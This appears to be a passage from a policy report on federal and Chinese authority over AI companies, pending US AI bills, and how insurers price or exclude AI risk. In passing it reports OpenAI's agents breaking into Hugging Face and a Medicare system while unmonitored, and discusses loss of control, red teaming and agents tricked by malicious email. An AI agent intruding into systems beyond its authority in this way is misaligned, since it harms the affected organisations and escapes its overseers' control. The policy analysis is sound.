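Deadlines also have a limit, because they usually run from the day a company discovers an incident. A 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it did. But it would not have shortened the time the breach went unnoticed, unless the law had also required the company to monitor its agents while they worked.

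## Government authority over AI firms

Federal power over AI firms is strong in some areas and missing in others, largely because Congress wrote most of the relevant laws for other purposes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there was no permit that US officials could suspend. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had barred Anthropic, another frontier developer, from its systems within a week of an unmet deadline.

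### Power, capacity and willingness

State authority has three parts. Legal power is what the law allows officials to do to a firm. Technical capacity is the staff, equipment and access they need to understand what the firm is doing. Political willingness is their readiness to act when the firm or its allies object.

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading companies' models before release but has little legal power. The companies take part voluntarily, and the institute can't stop a release. The FAA had the opposite problem with the 737 MAX. It had the power to refuse to certify the plane, but it largely left the checking to Boeing's employees.

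A government can quickly lose the will to use its powers over AI firms. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on military supply, to make developers report on how they trained and tested their most powerful models. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, although the act had not changed. Officials can also be willing to act but lack the legal power. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but a federal judge later found that no statute let him do that.

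### What the government can already do

| Power | What it allows | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Setting contract terms; excluding risky suppliers from government systems | Reaches only what the government and its contractors buy |
| Export controls | Requiring a licence to send chips, software or model weights abroad | Doesn't govern how a company builds and uses a model at home |
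| Defense Production Act | Putting government orders first; demanding information from industry | Designed to secure supplies; Congress has to keep renewing it |
| Emergency economic powers | Blocking dealings with foreign companies and people | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Consumer protection | Stopping unfair or deceptive practices | Usually applies after a false claim or an injury |

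Export controls come closest to treating a model itself as dangerous. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models (the learned numbers that make a model work). The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May. Export controls can apply even within an AI company, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as an export, but they wouldn't require the company to test its models.

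The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before others. It is unsettled whether he could use it to make a developer retrain a model without its safeguards, because that would mean demanding a product the company doesn't sell. Courts have also limited presidents' use of emergency powers. When President Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a wartime strike, the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. In 2020, judges stopped President Donald Trump from using the main emergency economic law against TikTok, partly because that law exempts "informational materials".

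Regulators can use consumer protection law to make companies delete AI models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models that it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. But the FTC can act only where there is deception or substantial injury, and its willingness to act varies. In December 2025, it cancelled its own order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake product reviews.

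None of these powers clearly lets an official require a developer to test a model and withhold it until it passes. In June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company had a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, the Defense Department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued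 that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

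Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced his ban on contractors. Hegseth then formally designated the company under two laws, so two courts heard the case.

The older law, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum warning that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it, and the department tested each new version before use. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, agencies were discussing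 how to use the company's new model, Mythos. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' private dealings with the company, but left the department free to end its contracts lawfully.

The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Congress sent challenges under it to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).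 The company might not be able to access an installed model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the department can't use an old one indefinitely. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of an over-constrained model shutting down in the middle of an operation.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside the neighbouring word "sabotage" and thought it required deceptive intent. A company that states its restrictions openly in a contract does not deceive anyone. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the department's terms and risking a designation.

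On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's order protects the company's other business.

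The department used its authority to loosen a developer's safety restrictions, so strong government power over AI firms doesn't necessarily bring stricter regulation. A later administration could use the same reading of the 2018 law to do the opposite, by refusing to buy from any developer that won't submit to outside tests. That would influence companies that want military contracts, but a developer could avoid the tests by giving up the sales.

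### What the bills would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led both main House proposals. They published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June and introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. The comparison below draws on two 2026 summaries from Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* and *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. It covers the FRONTIER Act as introduced, before its revisions of 19 November.

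| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| **Audits** | Licensed private auditors check whether large developers follow their safety plans and whether the plans are adequate | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; continuous assessment by a licensed auditor for the very largest |
| **Corrective orders** | Federal and state attorneys general can ask a court for an injunction | The Commerce Secretary can restrict a model in an emergency and set conditions for lifting the order |
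| **Power to stop a model** | No emergency power | Suspension for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one, renewable on a fresh finding |
| **Penalties** | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order, with criminal penalties if wilful |
| **State law** | Displaces laws aimed at AI model development for three years | Displaces state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |

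The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to comprehensive governance, mainly because of its emergency orders. These can cover models that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing with the agents that breached Hugging Face and Medicare. But before issuing an order, the Commerce Secretary has to find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending danger of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Neither breach came near that threshold. Developers would probably have had to report both as a "loss of control", but officials couldn't have ordered corrections on that basis alone.

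The bill's standard for an acceptable model may also be weaker than it sounds. Auditors for the largest developers assess whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose they expect a model to produce $200 billion in benefits and estimate a 1% chance that it causes a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on a simple comparison the model passes. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially if most of the benefits went to shareholders and the disaster harmed everyone.

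Both proposals would require audits only of companies above a revenue threshold, which in the June draft is more than $500 million a year. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at $50 million, but the company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A laboratory with rich investors and no product could therefore train a dangerous model without an audit. It would still have to report incidents and obey emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, which applies those duties to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials could raise the thresholds later, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower them.

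The fines would hurt a company near those thresholds more than a much larger one. One violation lasting a year would cost up to $365 million. That is about 7% of annual revenue for a developer with $5 billion, the minimum for the "very large" category, and less than 1% for one with $50 billion. Defying a 90-day emergency order would cost up to $900 million, though executives may worry more about prosecution.

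Developers would choose and pay their own auditors, who might hesitate to anger a client. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this with licences, independence rules and yearly reports on the auditing market from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. But it leaves out the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the Act gives employees a confidential channel for reporting dangers but does nothing to stop their employer from firing them. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, called the Act the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Purser, who had concerns about the June draft, praised the Act's auditing provisions and narrower preemption but still wanted some changes to the text.

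*Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed its own bill, which would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system escaping human control. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. Anthropic was therefore asking Congress to create one federal power while fighting another in court. The proposed power would depend on a specific danger instead of a disagreement over contract terms.

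### The fight over state laws

Disputes over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, have held up federal AI bills as much as disputes over any safety rule. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump tried to achieve a similar result by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. He also told agencies to consider withholding grants, including some broadband money, from the states concerned. The order called for a federal bill to preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

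An executive order can't repeal a state law. A judge can strike one down only if it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and without a federal AI statute there are few grounds for finding a conflict. The order's threat to states' grants is more immediate, but it matters most to states that need the money. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, found that states were regulating AI more six months after the order, although with narrower bills than the ones their governors had earlier blocked.

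Developers have a reasonable case for a single national standard. Fifty different state definitions of a safety incident would create a lot of paperwork, and no state has the federal government's classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. Preemption of state laws may be the main reason for companies that would otherwise oppose any law to accept a federal one.

The argument against preempting state AI laws is that Congress may trade real protections for weak ones. The June draft would have displaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data. Brad Carson of Public First said the draft turned the current floor on state law into a federal ceiling, Roll Call reported. His other organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, advertised against the idea in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. The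 FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption clause leaves alone general laws, rules on how people use AI, and protections for children. But Trahan's summary of the clause does not include the three-year limit that the June draft had.

The effect of a federal law that preempts state AI rules would depend heavily on who enforces it. If an administration declined to bring cases, Californians could be worse off than under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by letting state attorneys general enforce its audit and reporting duties, though only the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model. If a court struck down the federal rules but left the preemption clause standing, neither the federal rules nor the preempted state rules would apply. Congress settled a similar dispute over oil spills in 1990 by letting states keep their stricter rules, but only after the *Exxon Valdez* spill had made opposition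 embarrassing.

### Lindblom and the power of investment

Even a government with clear legal powers may hesitate to use them against companies it depends on. Charles Lindblom made the classic argument for this in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, business managers decide how much to invest, whom to hire and what to build. Officials need those decisions to go well, because voters punish them for unemployment and slow growth. Officials can forbid a company to do something, but they can't easily order it to invest. So they avoid policies that might discourage investment, often before anyone has complained.

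Businesses have structural power over governments, which requires no lobbying or donations. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom compared it to an automatic punishment. A company that cancels a factory because of a new tax may be considering only its expected profits, but the politicians who passed the tax still suffer.

But business often loses. David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) describes how American companies lost political fights over pollution, product safety and workplace safety in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the economy was strong and people took growth for granted. Companies regained influence once the economy weakened. Their structural power therefore seems to vary with how badly officials need investment and how likely they think it is to stop.

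By that measure, AI companies have a great deal of it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, although some of that money would have gone elsewhere without the AI boom. In October 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. If such companies lost value, millions of people's pension savings would shrink.

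Klaassen, Klonick and Smith report a $2.5 trillion technology sell-off in the days after the midterms, and connect it with investors' expectations of the new Congress. This looks like the punishment Lindblom predicted, and it came before any law had passed. He also predicted that politicians would retreat, but that can't be tested yet because the Democrats who won don't take control until January 2027. Share prices can also fall without companies building less, and some investors may have been looking for a reason to sell expensive stocks. A stronger test would be whether committee chairs weaken their bills after planned data-centre construction falls, particularly in their own states.

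The government's dependence on Anthropic's AI softened its punishment of the company but did not prevent it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he threatened Anthropic, and he needed up to six months to remove the model. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos, weeks after Trump had told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth could still make the threat because, as he told Anthropic, he had many other vendors to choose from. The industry as a whole has more of this structural power than any single company, so a rule that applied to every developer at once would face much more of it.

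Rivalry with China strengthens the industry's position in a way that Lindblom didn't describe. A frontier developer can put pressure on officials just by suggesting that rules at home would help China catch up, without threatening to move abroad. Even supporters of regulation accept part of the premise. Representative Erin Houchin began her remarks introducing the FRONTIER Act with her colleagues by saying that America must lead the world in AI, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Most voters in the Change Research poll preferred strict rules even at the risk of losing that lead, so officials may worry more about losing it than the people who elect them do.

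### The shortage of experts

Government also depends on AI firms for knowledge. The Trump administration's Tech Force set out in 2025 to hire 1,000 technologists and had hired ten by May 2026, according to Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The standard federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, and a frontier developer may pay an experienced researcher several times that.

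The Anthropic case suggests that officials who have strong legal powers but can't see inside a model to tell whether it is dangerous may end up excluding a whole company, or doing nothing. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority later accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining each use of the model. But the government conceded in the other case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

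The June draft would deal with this by putting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, into law. The centre could pay staff above the normal scale and would receive up to $100 million a year until 2029, plus fees. To count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has to spend at least $10 billion over three years, which is more than 30 times that $100 million per year. The centre can work with much less money than developers because checking a model costs far less than building one, but it needs enough people to notice when a private auditor has missed something.

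### China's bargain with its AI companies

China's government has much more control over its companies. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 302 such services by the end of 2024. A 2024 technical standard calls for providers to test models with at least 2,000 questions. At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. These requirements resemble a licence, but most of the risks listed in the standard concern a model's output, including criticism of the political system, and few concern whether the model could escape control.

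Even so, the Chinese government has worried about holding its companies back. The first draft of the 2023 rules required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version requires them only to take effective steps to improve it, and exempts models that a company hasn't offered to the public. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024. Its 2025 plan mentioned only legislation for AI's "healthy development".

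An earlier campaign against technology companies helps explain the caution. In November 2020, regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to begin. Regulators later imposed large fines on Alibaba and the ride-hailing company Didi, and Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value. As growth slowed, officials began to promise support, and in February 2025 President Xi Jinping met Ma and other founders in public. Angela Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese regulation tends to swing in this way between neglect, severity and retreat.

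So companies can have structural power even without competitive elections. China's leaders need growth, jobs and advanced technology, and private companies supply much of each. The leaders can punish a single company far more easily than American officials can, but they can't punish the whole industry indefinitely. China's experience also suggests that legal control of companies won't produce strict safety rules unless the government wants them.

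### The dangers of a strong regulator

The basic argument for giving government strong powers over AI firms is accountability. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and decisions about war or catastrophic risk affect people who never chose to use the company's products. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but shouldn't embed itself in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. The same reasoning supports strict safety rules, since a developer that decides alone whether its model is safe enough is also making a decision for people who can't vote it out.

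Officials can also abuse such powers. Just Security called the Anthropic designation unlawful under both statutes, and an article in Lawfare argued that the department could have dropped the company under ordinary procurement law. If Hegseth had only wanted a supplier with better terms, he wouldn't have needed to forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Few companies could risk such a loss by criticising an administration, and fewer would volunteer information to a regulator that might use it against them.

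The FRONTIER Act seems to anticipate this. An emergency order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and it expires. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary must justify the order. The bill also forbids federal officials to restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, so a president couldn't avoid these limits by invoking an older emergency power. These safeguards are better than those Anthropic had in March, but they still depend on judges who will closely examine a claim of national security. Appeals would go to the D.C. Circuit, where a panel deferred to Hegseth.

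A less obvious danger is that regulation protects the companies it is meant to control. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An audit that costs $20 million would burden smaller companies more, taking 20% of revenue at a company with $100 million in revenue but only 0.2% at one with $10 billion. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing this kind of regulatory capture through fear-mongering.

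The thresholds in the House proposals weaken that objection. A start-up earning $100 million would be exempt from the June draft's audits, and would face the FRONTIER Act's audits only if it was spending on the scale of a frontier developer. The objection is stronger for a challenger about to cross a threshold and for a company that gives its model away, because neither has the income of an established rival. The largest developers could also benefit indirectly, by employing most of the people qualified to write the standards. Stigler's theory gives legislators a reason to ask which parts of Anthropic's bill would cost Anthropic least, but it doesn't show that a rule is bad just because an incumbent supports it.

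### Public ownership

Some proposals would make government an owner as well as a regulator. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of developing the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, as it did with the atomic bomb. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), by Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, proposes a less drastic step, in which the government would build its own computing facilities and models alongside private ones so that it has skilled staff and an alternative supplier. The June draft contains a small version of this, a permanent national resource that offers researchers computing power and data.

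The US government has also begun to take stakes in companies. In August 2025, it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. A similar stake in a frontier developer would give the public part of the profits, but it would give officials little say over safety unless it came with voting control or a board seat. It would also give the government a new reason to regulate the company leniently, because the government would gain when the share price rose.

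A full takeover would remove the commercial race between American developers and let officials see everything the companies do. It would also be expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. Half of a company worth $1 trillion would cost $500 billion, roughly half of what the United States spends on defence in a year. Researchers might leave, and rivalry with other countries would continue.

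US nuclear power shows the risk of having one agency both promote an industry and regulate its safety. The federal government owned the country's reactors and nuclear fuel after 1946, and from 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had both roles in the private nuclear industry. Critics said the commission put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress split it and gave safety regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government that owned its frontier AI developers would need a similar division. A public laboratory also couldn't take the Defense Department to court, as Anthropic did, over how the military uses its models.

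## How insurers price AI risk, and why they often exclude it

An insurer has no authority over an AI company, but it decides whether to cover the company's losses and at what price, so it has a financial reason to find out how dangerous an AI system is. In 2026, many American insurers instead moved to exclude AI from their standard business policies, in large part because of how premiums are calculated.

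### What goes into a premium

An insurance premium has three parts:

premium = expected loss + expenses + charge for uncertainty

An insurance premium covers expected loss, expenses and a margin that pays the insurer for the chance that a year turns out much worse than average. Expected loss is how often a loss happens (frequency) multiplied by what it costs (severity). Expenses include staff, commissions and claims handling.

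Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. On average ten firms make a claim each year, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. The expected loss is the same if all 1,000 firms use one model that has a 1% chance per year of failing for everyone at once, but the insurer then pays, on average, nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

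The standard deviation, which measures how far results tend to stray from their average, shows the difference:

- independent failures: √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $3.1 million
- one shared failure: √(0.01 × 0.99) × $1 billion ≈ $99.5 million

If the insurer charges 10% of the standard deviation for uncertainty, the two cases compare as follows.

| | Independent failures | One shared model |
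|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3.1 million | $99.5 million |
| Premium per firm, before expenses | About $10,300 | About $19,950 |
| Money needed to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years | About $19 million | $1 billion |

The last row matters because regulators make insurers hold capital against very large losses, typically those expected only once in 200 years. In the shared case, premiums would supply about $20 million of the $1 billion, and investors would have to put up the rest. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for risking their money, that would add $49 million, or $49,000 per firm. Each firm would then pay about $59,000 a year to insure against an average loss of $10,000, and many would rather go without insurance.

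Selling more policies reduces the charge for uncertainty only when firms' failures are independent. In that case, insuring 10,000 firms lowers the charge from about $315 to $100 per firm. If the firms share a model, it stays at $9,950 however many sign up. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result that adding customers can't remove the part of the risk that comes from a common cause.

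Real AI failures fall somewhere between the two extremes. Suppose each firm's 1% risk is mostly its own, but once in a thousand years the shared model fails for everyone. The standard deviation is then about $31 million and the premium about $13,150. But the insurer needs only about $18 million to cover its losses in 99.5% of years, slightly less than when every failure was independent, because the shared failure falls in the other 0.5%. A rule based on 1-in-200-year losses could therefore leave an insurer unable to pay $1 billion in claims.

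### Silent coverage, exclusions and reinsurance

Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. They can pass some of this risk on through reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. But a reinsurer faces the same problem on a larger scale if it covers twenty insurers whose customers all depend on the same AI model.

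An insurer can't charge for accumulation risk it doesn't know it has. Much of the AI risk in insurers' portfolios comes from silent coverage, where an ordinary policy covers an AI loss only because its wording doesn't mention AI. Affirmative coverage expressly includes AI losses and sets terms for them. An exclusion is a clause that removes a type of loss from a policy.

As of March 2026, silent coverage made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The paper is the most detailed account of how to insure AI, but several of its authors would profit from a larger market. Lead author Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon.

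Insurers faced a similar problem with hacking about twenty years ago, when they found that ordinary property and liability policies were covering losses nobody had priced, a problem known as "silent cyber". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how they responded with exclusions and separate cyber policies. The separate market grew, but Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach.

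### Why AI is hard to price

A car insurer can estimate next year's crashes from decades of past ones, but AI agents have a short history, and much of it is private. Companies settle many lawsuits out of court, and public databases of AI incidents rarely record what an incident cost.

AIUC combined several public measures of AI incidents and found that the total roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Usage grew faster, by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years. But the index mixes lawsuits with news reports and the accounts that AI companies have banned, so AI looks more dangerous when a company bans more users. Trout and colleagues say the data can't support strong conclusions.

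The worst losses appear to be growing. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline later had to pay a customer a few hundred dollars. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google, alleging that false statements in Google's AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies. If losses become less frequent but more severe, the expected loss could rise or fall, but the amount insurers add to premiums for uncertainty probably rises.

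Models also change faster than insurance policies do. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, so it grows about eightfold during a one-year policy. Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. Insurers usually offer a little cover for a new risk and expand it as data come in, but here the data would come from models that customers no longer use.

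It is unclear who will have to pay for many AI losses. The developer, the company that built a product on the model and the business that deployed it might each blame the others. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for their systems' mistakes, which leaves customers with the loss. Courts are starting to decide such questions, and American consumers filed some 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. A single appeal ruling could make thousands of policyholders liable at the same time, creating accumulation risk even when no two AI systems fail together.

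The most obvious source of accumulation is that three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. In 2025, a single update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering reached every customer using the model, and OpenAI withdrew it a week later. Agents may also set off failures in one another, as automated traders have done in stock-market crashes.

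A total failure may be less likely than the market shares suggest, because each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, most companies that build AI products keep a backup with another provider, and developers patch flaws quickly. Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, but they expect that to change quickly.

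Finally, customers know more about their own systems than insurers do. If an insurer charges everyone the average price, careful firms may find insurance too expensive while careless ones buy it. The average customer then becomes riskier and the insurer has to raise the price, which drives away more careful firms. Insurers call this adverse selection, and they can prevent it only by telling good systems from bad ones.

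### Tests instead of claims

Underwriters, the people who decide which risks to accept and at what price, can look at the system itself when they have no record of past claims. Trout and colleagues set out a formula for this:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. Underwriters can estimate probability from performance evaluations, which run the system on realistic tasks and count how often it fails. They can estimate severity by combining the cost of similar human mistakes with the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make the system do as much damage as possible. Exposure is how much the customer uses the system, which the model provider could report directly, much as a device in a truck reports miles driven.

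The other terms adjust the result. Underwriters would charge less for a system with strong safeguards and more for one that works in finance, where an error can bring fines. They might ask whether the agent only recommends actions or carries them out, and who at the company can stop it. They could also look for safeguards such as the "rule of two", which allows an agent to do no more than two of three things: process untrusted input, read private data, and communicate with outsiders or make important changes. A malicious email could still trick an agent that reads both email and private files, but the agent could not send the files out.

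As an invented example, suppose a bank's customer-service agent handles 1 million conversations a year, tests suggest that 1 in 50,000 will lead to a claim, and the average claim costs $10,000. The expected loss is $200,000. The underwriter multiplies that by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for the financial sector and 1.2 for accumulation, which gives $288,000. Dividing by 0.9, for a 10% profit margin, gives a premium of $320,000. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so a real insurer would have to add them.

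The multipliers would be partly guesswork at first, but the probability is harder to estimate because tests are bad at measuring rare failures. If an agent gets through 10,000 test conversations without a serious mistake, an insurer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That could still mean 300 failures in a million conversations, which would cost $3 million at $10,000 each. To be equally confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 50,000, the insurer would need about 150,000 clean tests. Automated testing makes that feasible for a chatbot, but testing is much less feasible for a failure that might happen once in the lifetime of the technology.

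Tests also go out of date. Trout and colleagues recommend repeating them regularly, for example quarterly, with a full annual audit. AIUC sells certification under a standard that works this way, so the recommendation would bring it business. The recommendation is still sensible, because a customer may replace its model halfway through the policy.

Xu and colleagues propose a finer method that prices each task from the agent's own logs. Their software classifies every action by how irreversible it is and how much it could affect, then combines that with what the customer has at stake. Deleting a bank's records, for example, could cost far more than deleting a file in a test folder. In a simulated portfolio, this method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. But the researchers generated the simulated losses with their own rules, so the result mainly shows that the method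 works if those rules are right. On 5,000 real logs from coding agents, the risk score predicted failure only weakly. Given one task that failed and one that succeeded, it rated the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that an insurer can price an agent only in a defined role with limited permissions, because an agent that can do anything has no comparable history. Frontier developers sell models that customers can use for almost anything, so an insurer may find it much easier to cover a hospital's scheduling agent than the company that trained its underlying model.

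Insurers have sometimes priced a new technology well with very little data. In the 1970s they estimated that a serious nuclear accident would happen about once per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. A government report from the same period put it at once per 20,000 years. But the insurers' engineers could inspect reactors that stayed much the same for years, while AI companies replace their models in months and may not want to let outsiders examine them.

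### The exclusions of 2026

Most American insurers base their general liability policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone, damages property, or harms someone through its publicity, for example by libel. In July 2025, ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could use from January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of the three main exclusion forms.

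| Form | What it excludes, if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a firm's products or finished work |

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses", such as text, images or code. The definition applies equally to a program that drafts adverts and an agent that moves money, although the agent can do far more harm.

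By April 2026, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use ISO's generative AI exclusion forms or their own equivalents (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). Trout and colleagues also list Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance. State insurance regulators have approved more than 80% of such filings.

It is harder to say how many businesses have lost cover. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 filings for AI exclusions by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Each filing covers a single state, so one insurer using one form across the country could account for dozens. A filing also only allows an insurer to add the exclusion, and insurers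 may apply it to every customer or to hardly any.

The exclusions do not affect every kind of AI loss. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for instance, the costs of investigating and repairing the damage would normally have fallen under a cyber policy, which these three forms don't alter. Errors-and-omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional work, are also separate, although insurers have begun to file AI exclusions for those too.

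### What insurers will cover

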